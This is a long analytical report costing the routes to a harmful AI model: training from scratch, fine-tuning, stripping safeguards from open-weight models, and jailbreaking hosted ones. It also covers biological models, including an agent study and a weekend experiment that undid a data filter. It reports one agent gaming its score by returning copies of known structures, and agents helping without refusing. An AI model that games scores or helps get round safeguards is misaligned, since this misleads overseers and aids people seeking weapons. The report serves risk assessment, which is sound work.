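# The cost of training a harmful AI model compared with bypassing the safeguards of existing ones

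## The routes to a harmful model and what counts as cost

Someone who wants an AI system's help with serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, can train a model for the purpose or get past the safeguards of a model that somebody else trained. These options differ greatly in cost. The difference matters for rules and defences because limiting who may train large models doesn't stop people from downloading one, and they can also avoid a stricter filter on a company's chatbot by using something else. Comparing the options requires knowing how developers make a model, where they put its protections, and what an attacker has to pay for on each route.

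### How developers make a language model

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. The weights are set by training rather than written by a programmer. The model makes a prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number of examples. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

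The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first gather and clean the training data. They then pretrain the model, which is usually the most expensive stage. Over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns language, facts and, broadly, how those facts relate from material across the internet. The result is a base model, which developers have not yet trained to act as an assistant or refuse requests.

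Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Bengio and colleagues rate this stage as moderately demanding in computing and highly demanding in labour, since people write examples and grade answers, although developers increasingly use artificially generated material instead. Developers use fine-tuning to train models to refuse harmful requests, among other behaviours. They reward the model for refusing, and many also construct attacks on it and train it to withstand them.

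Refusal training comes late, after the model has acquired its knowledge. It changes what the model will answer but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so an attacker who undoes it gets the knowledge without paying for the training that produced it. With data filtering, the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. This is harder to reverse, but sorting so much data is expensive and error-prone, and whether a text is hazardous often depends on context.

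### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Refusal training and data filtering shape the model's weights. Filters, account checks and monitoring are applied outside the model by the software and the company running it, and whether an attacker faces them depends on how the developer released the model.

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users reach it only through the company's interface. The company can therefore use several layers of protection. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter both what users send and what the model returns, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and close accounts. It can also fix a weakness for every user at once by making the change on its own servers.

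Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, but the download includes only the safeguards built into those weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper, reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that hosted models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that users can run such a model on a local machine or on rented cloud computers without sharing data with its developer. Hospitals and banks value this confidentiality, but it also makes misuse harder for anyone to spot.

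Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Hosting websites can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual offenders, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else kept. If the developer publishes a safer version, users can ignore it.

Some arrangements fall between open-weight and hosted models. A company may run an open-weight model as an online service with its own filters, but an attacker can avoid them by downloading the same model. Other companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. For costing purposes, that arrangement belongs with hosted models because the company can still inspect what customers do and withdraw access.

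### The routes, from most to least built anew

**Pretraining a model** means gathering data, obtaining chips and training from scratch. The actor decides what goes into the model and never adds refusals, so there are no safeguards to bypass. But the actor pays for everything, which Bengio and colleagues estimate at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading general-purpose system. A model for one narrow purpose can be much smaller, so specialised biological models, trained on protein or genetic sequences or structures rather than mainly on text, need a separate cost estimate.

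**An actor can fine-tune an open-weight model that never had refusal training.** Some developers publish base models, which have no refusals to remove, so the actor pays only to turn general knowledge into useful help with a particular task. This saves nearly the whole cost of pretraining. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at the policy institute RAND, said in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that whoever holds stolen weights avoids paying for computing, data, talent and infrastructure, and that running the model afterwards is cheap by comparison. A lawful download brings the same saving. However, fine-tuning on a modest budget will rarely make a weak base model as good as a strong one.

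In **safeguard removal**, the actor takes a finished open-weight assistant and alters its weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer has already paid for pretraining and for the work of making the model useful. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA note that modifying a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. They also note that third parties may modify and redistribute a model before it reaches its next user, so some actors will not need to alter it themselves.

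**Jailbreaking a hosted model.** A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block; a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. The actor does not have to build a model and may reach a stronger one than any available for download. But the model runs on the company's servers, where the company monitors its use, and the jailbreak works only until the company blocks it.

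Someone who stole the weights of a leading hosted model could use it as freely as a downloaded one, but Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025.

### Five kinds of cost

*Compute* is the arithmetic that training requires. Researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and convert the total into a cost using the price of buying or renting chips. The estimate needs a date, because chip prices change and better methods reduce the operations needed for the same result.

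*Data* covers collecting, cleaning and, where necessary, creating the training material. Ordinary text is plentiful, but material on dangerous specialist subjects may be scarce or secret, and collecting it can attract attention.

*Skilled labour* includes the engineers who can carry out the training or alteration, and people who know the harmful subject well enough to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. A budget that leaves out these subject experts will be too low. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the three key inputs to modern AI. Algorithms have no separate line in an attacker's budget because they are either freely available in published work or known to the people the attacker hires.

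*Running the model* is the cost of using it once it exists, whether for hardware and electricity, cloud rental, or a hosting company's fees. Analysts could once treat this cost as minor, but many recent models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing at each use. The largest open-weight models also need hardware that few households own, so someone who downloads one for free may still be unable to run it.

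*Exposure to detection* is the chance that somebody notices, multiplied by the severity of the consequences. Police attention, a closed account and the loss of months of preparation all count as costs, although none is a direct expense. Almost nobody can observe a person running a small model at home. Renting cloud computers leaves a payment record, and using a hosted model leaves the requests themselves on the company's machines.

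Adding these five into one dollar figure loses information, most of all about time. Safeguard removal is a one-off cost. Once someone has altered the file, it stays altered, and a thousand people can copy it for the price of the download. A jailbreak of a hosted model is a recurring cost, because developers keep updating their models against newly discovered attacks and attackers must keep looking for new ones. Over any period, then:

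total cost = one-off cost + (number of fixes × cost of a new jailbreak) + (number of uses × running cost per use)

Suppose that removing a model's safeguards costs $600, that finding a working jailbreak costs $100, and that the company blocks each jailbreak after a month. (These figures are invented and leave out running costs.) For a single afternoon's use, the jailbreak costs a sixth as much as removal. Over a year, the actor needs twelve jailbreaks, which cost $1,200, twice as much as removal. If ten people share the altered file and split the cost, each pays $60, less than the price of one jailbreak. Which route is cheaper depends on how long the actor needs the model and on who else has already done the work, and a headline figure doesn't show either.

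| Route | One-off costs | Recurring costs | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a model | Compute, data, a skilled team | Running the model | Chip suppliers, cloud companies, intelligence services |
| Fine-tuning a base model | Task data, some compute and labour | Running the model | A cloud company, if the actor rents |
| Safeguard removal | The alteration, or nothing if a copy already circulates | Running the model | A cloud company, if the actor rents |
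| Jailbreaking a hosted model | Little | New jailbreaks after each fix, new accounts after each ban, usage fees | The company that hosts the model |

Labour causes a similar problem. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on costing attacks from a book about secure servers, cautions that its estimates assume an attacker who hires others for every task. An attacker with the necessary skill would face quite different costs, which might be better measured in hours than dollars. For example, a capable graduate student could spend a week doing work that a criminal group would pay a specialist to do.

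### Three actors and the analyst's task

Whether a cost is high or low depends on the attacker's budget. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused to match defences to adversaries. Three actors are enough to compare the routes to a harmful model. Their budgets and habits are assumptions chosen to cover the range of attackers, and an analyst with better information about a particular threat should replace them.

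The individual has $1,000, an ordinary computer and some spare time. They can rent a little computing power but cannot hire anyone, so the routes available to them depend on their own skill.

The criminal group has $1 million, enough to pay specialists and rent powerful hardware. It expects to use the model many times, which favours one-off costs over recurring ones. It accepts a limited risk of arrest as part of doing business.

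The state has at least $100 million, its own scientists and possibly its own data centres. The $100 million is a minimum because the top level on RAND's scale allows up to $1 billion for a single operation. The state's officials have little to fear from the police at home, but exposure still matters if a hosting company, or the government of the country where it is based, could learn what the programme is working on.

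The method for combining actors and routes comes from *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), which puts an attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath, each broken down into steps. The costs of steps that must all succeed are added together, but where the attacker has a choice, only the cheapest option counts. Schneier's example is a safe that a burglar might open by picking the lock, cutting the metal or learning the combination. The cheapest approach without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to push the bribe up to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, the price of hiring thugs to make threats instead. Similarly, a stronger safeguard on one route to a harmful model raises an attacker's cost only as far as that of the next cheapest route.

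The analyst first states what the model must be able to do, and how reliably, because "a harmful model" is too vague a goal to price. A small open-weight model without refusals may cost almost nothing and write a passable scam email, yet be useless for finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software. Setting its price beside that of jailbreaking a leading hosted model would compare two different products. The analyst then rules out every route that cannot meet the requirement. (How much the model adds to what the actor could do without it, its marginal risk, is a separate question.) For each actor, the analyst estimates the five costs of the remaining routes over the period of intended use, drops any route that exceeds the budget or the risk the actor will accept, and chooses the cheapest that remains. Schneier adds that the values in such a diagram change as attacks become easier and information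 improves, so every estimate needs a date.

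## What it costs to train a general-purpose model from scratch

Pretraining is the most expensive way to produce a harmful model. Its largest cost is computing, which is fairly easy to estimate from four numbers: the total number of calculations, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed the training run achieves in practice, and the hourly price of a chip.

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600)

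cost = chip-hours × hourly price

Chip speed is in FLOP per second, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The share achieved is always well below 100% because chips are idle part of the time while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and that the later GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 × 10²⁵. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If each chip achieves 40% of that speed, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, and a training run the size of GPT-4's takes about 13.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $28 million. The run would take 58 days on ten thousand chips and almost 200 years on a single machine with eight.

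This is the cost of repeating GPT-4's training computation on newer chips, not what OpenAI paid. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, gives estimates of $50 million to $100 million for the original training.

Developers often don't disclose how many operations (FLOP) a training run took. Analysts then estimate the total with a rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. For models that use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, analysts count only the active weights.

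### What a chip-hour costs in late 2026

Two dollars an hour was a fair price for renting an H100 in 2025 but is too low now. The price was $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the GPT-4 example costs $41 million.

The hourly price of an H100 varies with how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. Customers who commit for a year pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. At prices from $2.35 to $3.53 an hour, the same GPT-4 calculation gives a cost of $33 million to $49 million.

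Older chips normally get cheaper, but in 2026 they became more expensive to rent. H100 rents rose 35% from January and rents for the H200, a version with more memory, rose 160%, according to figures from the data firm Ornn cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

A faster chip does not necessarily save money either. EconoTimes' November price for Nvidia's newer B200 was $9.52 an hour, so a B200 would have to do more than three times the work of an H100 to be better value. Published prices for the newest chips also differ widely. EconoTimes gave $10.85 for the B300 in the same week that an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* stood at $7.19. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily chip-rental prices in late 2026, says prices vary with the chip, provider, type of service and contract.

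Large customers can negotiate lower prices. SpaceX offered a block of about 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour for early 2027, against a market price of $6.53, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. But few customers can use a block of that size, and smaller ones may find nothing to rent at short notice. SemiAnalysis described on-demand capacity as sold out across all chip types in early 2026. Someone who needs thousands of chips for two months has to sign a contract with a supplier, who will know roughly what the customer is doing.

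### The frontier

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as GPT-4. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. At $2.95 per H100-hour, it would cost about $726 million.

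Applying the formula to Grok 4's FLOP at 40% gives a higher result, 347 million chip-hours and just over $1 billion. Epoch's estimate of chip-hours implies that xAI achieved about 56% of the chips' nominal speed, which is high. Epoch says that its inputs rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and that the uncertainty is significant. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than $700 million to $1 billion at current rents.

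No public compute estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. If the trend at the time of Epoch's analysis continued, there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Matching the best hosted model would therefore probably cost at least high hundreds of millions of dollars for the final training run alone, but nobody outside the companies can give an exact figure.

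### What a final-run figure leaves out

All the figures so far are for a single successful run. Such figures cause confusion, and the best-known example is the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave as the cost of training its V3 model, released in December 2024.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training the model cost $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the final stage, which turns the model into an assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The company used its own cluster of 2,048 chips, so the estimate is what renting them would have cost at that price.

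DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are consistent with the size of its model, though some people doubted them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which mentions these doubts, compares DeepSeek's total with the 30.84 million H100-hours, about eleven times as many, that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that performed about as well as V3 or worse. The rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. To do that in the reported time, each chip had to sustain about a third of the H100's nominal speed, which is ordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a somewhat different method and arrives at 2.5 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing.

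So the claim about the final run is believable, but people are wrong to quote it as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's table doesn't include experiments, data or salaries. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments considering a national model, that published training costs often cover only the final run.

Experiments are probably the largest omission. Developers test many training methods at small scale before committing to a long run, because they want to be sure of the method first, as Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP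 to train, which would cost about $89 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% of the chips' peak speed. That is less than 2% of the 2024 budget, but the budget also paid for other models and for unsuccessful research, so the ratio doesn't show what an imitator would spend. Someone who follows published methods can avoid many of the failed experiments, though Lu and colleagues note that many of the most effective techniques are secret or poorly documented.

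Hardware failures add to the cost. Over one 54-day period in Meta's pretraining of Llama 3 405B, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Lu and colleagues report that faults in the chips or their memory caused more than half of the stoppages. A team with good recovery software loses only minutes each time, but a team without it can lose days while still paying rent on every chip.

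Training data is expensive to prepare, even though it is cheap to copy, because the developer has to collect trillions of tokens, clean them, and find a mixture of code, languages and subjects that gives the model general ability. Lu and colleagues treat choosing the mixture as a skill in its own right.

### What small budgets buy

Several organisations have pretrained a capable model for a few million dollars in chip time and published the details. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained Olmo 3.1, a model with 32 billion weights, on 1,024 H100s at a reported cost of about $2.75 million. Switzerland's Apertus, with 70 billion weights, took about 6 million chip-hours. Lu and colleagues compiled both figures from the developers' own reports.

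| Model | Starting point | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | From scratch | 6.1 trillion | 1.4 million | $4.1 million |
| DeepSeek V3 | From scratch | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 million | $8.2 million |
| Apertus 70B | From scratch | About 15 trillion | About 6 million | $18 million |
| Llama-SEA-LION 70B | Meta's Llama 3 | 200 billion, plus instruction data | 76,000 | $225,000 |

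The last column applies the H100 price to every chip, since the H200 and H800 do this arithmetic at about the same speed. Apertus used H200s, and renting those at EconoTimes' November price of $6.88 would bring its cost to $41 million, but a buyer in late 2026 would choose the older H100.

By the rule of thumb, Olmo's developers achieved about 24% of nominal chip speed and the Apertus team about 29%, both below the assumed 40%. The reported hours may include some later stages, in which case the true shares are a little higher. These were competent teams with good hardware, and a clandestine group would be unlikely to do better. At 25%, the cost in the GPT-4 example rises from $41 million to $66 million.

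V3 is the clearest example of what the money buys in performance. *LLMs4All* reports that it matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best hosted models of 2024, on benchmarks. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o used more than ten times as much compute as V3. V3's final run, which cost $5.6 million, therefore bought performance close to the frontier of its day. Methods improve every year, so the same money should buy more now, but the frontier has also advanced. An actor who needs the abilities of a 2026 model would gain little from reproducing V3's two-year-old performance.

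What a given budget achieves depends largely on the team's skill. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. An inexperienced team working from published papers would probably produce a weaker model than V3 for the same money.

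Unlike the other three models, SEA-LION was built from a model that was already pretrained, Meta's Llama 3. Its Singaporean developers continued training Llama 3 on 200 billion tokens, with an emphasis on Southeast Asian languages. Meta had used about 6.4 million chip-hours on the 70-billion-weight version, and the Singaporean team added 76,000, or a little over 1%. News reports about cheap national or start-up models often describe projects of this kind. An analyst who takes one as evidence of the cost of pretraining, without checking where the initial weights came from, will underestimate that cost by a factor of about a hundred.

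The formula can also help identify incomplete figures. A smaller SEA-LION model with 9 billion weights reportedly took 1,350 H100-hours to train and went through 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining. That many tokens would take about 7,500 chip-hours at 40% of full speed, and more than 1,350 even at full speed, so the published hours probably cover only part of the work.

### Distillation

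Developers can also cut costs by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student learns more from each token than it would from ordinary web text, because the teacher's answers are cleaner and can include the intermediate steps of a solution. If the developer has the teacher's weights, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone.

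Distillation is now a normal part of model development. DeepSeek used it in the last stage of training V3, according to Lu and colleagues, so the $5.576 million figure also leaves out the cost of making the teacher model. Google used distillation for Gemma 2 rather than simply adding more data. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron gives an idea of the possible savings. Nvidia started from Llama 3, altered its structure, and then used 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion of further pretraining. Together, that is about 1% of the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train the original.

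Distillation replaces the expensive final refinements of a model but does little to replace pretraining, so the saving depends on how much training the student model has already had. Suppose a hosted teacher model charges $10 per million tokens of output (an invented price). A billion tokens would cost $10,000, and training a 32-billion-weight student on them would take about 130 chip-hours, or roughly $400. This can be cheap if the student is an existing open-weight model that only needs to improve at one kind of task. But a student that starts from nothing needs trillions of tokens to learn language and general facts. Buying 6.1 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Olmo, would cost $61 million at the same price, about fifteen times the chip rental for training Olmo.

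A student model trained on a teacher's outputs also picks up the teacher's errors along with its abilities, and it will rarely be better than the teacher at the things it has copied. When the teacher's developer releases a stronger version, whoever is training the student has to collect outputs again to copy it. Companies that host models generally forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and they can look for the pattern of use left by collecting millions of answers.

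Someone with a harmful purpose faces a further obstacle, because a hosted teacher with working safeguards refuses the questions whose answers the student is supposed to learn. The actor would have to jailbreak the teacher repeatedly, across a very large number of requests, all on the company's servers. With an open-weight teacher that has no working safeguards, the actor already has a model that will help, and distillation adds only a smaller copy that is cheaper to run. Distillation can make a general-purpose model cheaper, but it doesn't give the actor a separate way to a harmful capability in either case.

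### The team, and who could afford it

Lu and colleagues list the expertise that a national project needs: data engineering, large computing systems, model training, and testing the model for dangerous behaviour. An actor who wants a harmful model can skip most of the testing but still needs the other skills. People who have done this work before are scarce and very well paid, and losing one lead designer can delay a frontier project by months or years. Newcomers also face what the guide calls a "design tax", because choices about a model's structure depend more on experience than on calculation.

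There is no standard figure for the size of such a team, so this budget for a model of V3's class is an illustration. It allows $7.5 million for 30 people at $250,000 each for a year, $8.2 million for the final run at late-2026 GPU rental prices, twice that for experiments and failed runs, and $2 million for data. The total is about $34 million, six times DeepSeek's headline number. The allowance for experiments is the weakest of these assumptions. An experienced team might need half as much, and a new one could easily need double.

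The individual with $1,000 can rent about 340 chip-hours, enough for 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A common guideline, which *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* applies to V3, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, $1,000 pays for training a model with about 2 billion weights on 40 billion tokens. Such a model can write fluent sentences but would be useless for specialist work, and anyone can download a far better one for free.

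The criminal group has $1 million. If it spent everything on chips it could afford about 340,000 chip-hours, a quarter of Olmo's run, with nothing left for staff. It would also have to recruit experienced engineers for a year of work without any of them talking, when those engineers can earn as much legally. A group with that budget could train a small language model, but it would be buying something inferior to what is already free. (A narrow model, such as one trained on biological sequences, is a different calculation.)

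Only the state can realistically pretrain a useful general-purpose model. Its minimum budget of $100 million covers a V3-class project, which costs $34 million. A GPT-4-scale run costs $41 million at late-2026 prices, but the same allowance for experiments would bring the project to more than $120 million before salaries, so it would require a state with a larger budget or a more efficient design. Matching Grok 4 would cost most of a billion dollars for the final run alone.

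For some states, getting the chips is harder than paying for them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the bans on chip shipments. The paper takes DeepSeek's V3 model as evidence that such controls cannot completely stop a determined country from approaching the frontier. The United States has since tightened its controls. According to The Business Times, it announced in November 2026 that shipments of advanced chips to four South-East Asian countries would need its permission, and that it would soon act against data centres that rent restricted hardware to Chinese firms. A state subject to such rules may have to pay well above the market rent, or use slower chips for longer.

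A state with its own data centre runs less risk of detection. Training V3 took 2,048 chips about two months, a small run by industry standards. Lee (2025) calculated for Epoch, in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, that by December 2025 the largest AI data centre could complete more than 20 runs on the scale of GPT-4 every month. A project of V3's size would be hard to pick out among ordinary commercial and scientific work, unless the state had to rent the chips abroad or one of the 30 people revealed it.

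## What it costs to build or alter a specialised biological model

Building a model from scratch is cheapest when it performs only one task. A specialised biological model can be trained without the trillions of tokens that a general-purpose model needs, because its only task may be to predict a protein's shape or suggest a sequence that would fold into a given shape. These models are smaller than leading language models and therefore easier to train, share and modify, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Developers typically release them with open weights.

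Many specialised biological models take sequences as input rather than questions, so, unlike chatbots, they receive no harmful requests to refuse. Developers who want a safeguard in the weights usually filter the training data instead. An actor can get around this by training a new model on unfiltered data or by further training a filtered model on the data the developer left out.

### Computing and labour

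AlphaFold 2, a well-known specialised biological model from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in April 2026, estimates that training it cost around $1 million at 2021 cloud prices, and that the same training could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. At $2.95 an hour, $50,000 buys about 17,000 H100-hours, a little over 1% of what Olmo took. Repeating GPT-4's training computation would cost about 800 times as much as the $50,000 estimate.

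Labour is harder to estimate. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months, which is one person-year of work. By contrast, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *ReproBAIT* that a project to retrain AlphaFold 2 from scratch took dozens of academics.

Under the same assumptions as the budget for a V3-class model, a specialised biological model would cost $400,000, compared with $34 million for the general-purpose model. That consists of $250,000 for a person-year, $50,000 for the final training run and $100,000 for experiments and failed runs. This figure assumes a team as capable as the MIT students and data that is ready to use. It may be too low for the best tools of the next few years, since Righetti and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that training compute for leading biological models is growing by a factor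 of two to four each year.

### When data is the limit

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. Righetti and colleagues put the cost of producing the archive at about $12 billion, which is 12,000 times their estimate for the model's original training and 240,000 times their estimate for training it in 2026.

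Anyone can download the archive for free, so copying AlphaFold 2 doesn't require paying the $12 billion. The figure is a warning of how much the data could cost for capabilities that have no such archive. If the necessary measurements are public, an actor pays only to find and clean them. Otherwise the actor has to run laboratory experiments or, if someone is keeping the results private, steal them.

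Suppose, using invented figures, that a narrow model needs 10,000 new laboratory measurements at $50 each, $50,000 of computing and $250,000 of labour, for a total of $800,000. Free computing would reduce the total by 6%, and software that replaced the engineers entirely would reduce it by 31%. If another laboratory published the measurements, the cost would fall by 63% for every actor.

Cheaper chips do little to help an actor who is limited by a lack of data, but a newly published dataset can help a great deal. Whether the actor builds a new model or alters an existing one also matters less, because both require the missing data.

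Experiments in biology take much longer and cost more than testing software, which gives a developer an answer within minutes. Stef van Grieken, whose company Cradle sells protein-engineering software, makes this comparison in R&D World's *Cradle’s CEO on the AI agent boom*. The actor faces this delay again after training, since only an experiment can show whether a protein the model proposes does what it should.

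Data may not be the limit for every harmful capability. Righetti and colleagues think it may be a strong constraint, but they quote an earlier argument by Halstead that some models trained on little data and compute could still give significant help with a narrow task. They expect the importance of data to vary between biological problems in ways that are hard to predict. The supply of data is also growing. Drug companies and research funders are paying for new measurements for good medical reasons, and AI systems could gather results now scattered across the appendices of published articles. Analysts therefore need to assess data separately for each capability, even when the compute estimate is low.

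### Can a coding agent replace the engineers?

A coding agent is a language model set up to write and run programs over a long task with little supervision. If an agent can do the work of the three MIT students, most of the labour cost disappears. Such an agent would also weaken the common protection of publishing a paper about a tool but keeping its code and weights private. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) gives this concern as the reason for testing the agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also expects in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from public literature and software.

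AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, called ReproBAIT. They chose three tools of increasing complexity: a generator of drug-like molecules whose code is private, a designer of protein sequences, and a generator of protein structures. Each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's original paper. It had 12 hours on a single A10, a modest data-centre chip, and no internet access. Each of the four agents made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full paper, for a total of 72 attempts.

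The researchers scored each attempt as a percentage of the original tool's result on one measure.

| Tool | Average score with the full paper, across agents | Average cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule generator (least complex) | 99% to 101% | $12.73 |
| Protein-sequence designer | 77% to 110% | $19.22 |
| Protein-structure generator (most complex) | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

The costs cover the agent's usage fees and the rented chip. They don't include the data, which the researchers supplied.

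Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute scores above 100% to agents concentrating on the one measure that was scored, which the original developers had no reason to do. Such scores therefore don't mean that an agent built a better tool. For the molecule generator, the measure was the share of outputs that were chemically valid, and a valid molecule need not have any useful effect in the body.

No agent succeeded with the most complex tool, despite some high scores. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% by returning copies of known protein structures instead of training a model. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but its structures almost entirely lacked one of the two main folding patterns in natural proteins. Kimi K3 scored zero in all six attempts. The time limit may partly explain these failures, because the original developers' code also scored zero after 12 hours on the same chip.

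For the protein-sequence designer, the original code reached 89% of the published performance under those conditions. When the code is public, an actor can therefore get most of the performance cheaply without an agent's ingenuity. Agents matter more when the code is private.

The agents may also have seen some of the answers during their own training. The protein-sequence designer dates from 2022, and its code is public. Muthupandiyan and colleagues used another language model to look for signs of memorisation in the records of each attempt. It found clear signs in 7 of the 72 attempts and suggestive ones in 17 more, and 17 of these 24 attempts involved the protein-sequence designer. Direct copying was limited, with no agent's code overlapping the original by more than 6.3% on average, whether the agent had the abstract or the paper. The researchers call the evidence of memorisation moderate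 and can't determine how much memorisation helped.

The best evidence on how the results apply to a tool that an agent has never encountered comes from the private molecule generator. Only 3 of 24 attempts with it showed signs of recall, but it was also the easiest of the three tools. Access to the full paper raised the average score on the protein-sequence designer from 84.5% to 92.2% but had no clear effect on the other two tools.

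ReproBAIT suggests that an agent that already has the data can rebuild one function of a fairly simple tool for tens of dollars, even if it takes several attempts. The paper covers only three tools, which is too few to show the limit of what agents can rebuild, and the same method would cost far more for a tool that needs more computing.

The actor also has to know whether the result is any good. In ReproBAIT, somebody with biological knowledge had written a scoring program to guide the agents. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight software projects. The report found that much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results.

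Using a hosted agent adds some risk of detection, because the company can see the work and may block it. Claude Fable 5 refused all the ReproBAIT tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did not refuse them, and its best attempt at the protein-sequence designer reached 97.7%. Someone with enough hardware could run Kimi K3 without a company monitoring the work.

### A weekend's work on a filtered model

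Altering an existing model avoids most of the computing needed to build one. Righetti and colleagues tested how much skill it takes, using an open-weight model of genetic sequences. Its developers had filtered many viruses out of the training data, including those that infect humans. Over a weekend in March 2026, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, worked with a coding agent to repeat an earlier experiment in undoing that filter.

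The attempt cost about $760. The article describes this sum once as chip rental plus the agent's usage fees and once as computing, so it may not include the fees. It also excludes the engineer's time, which would cost about $2,000 for two working days at $250,000 a year, although most of the weekend was spent waiting for the training to finish. The agent never refused or asked about the purpose of the work.

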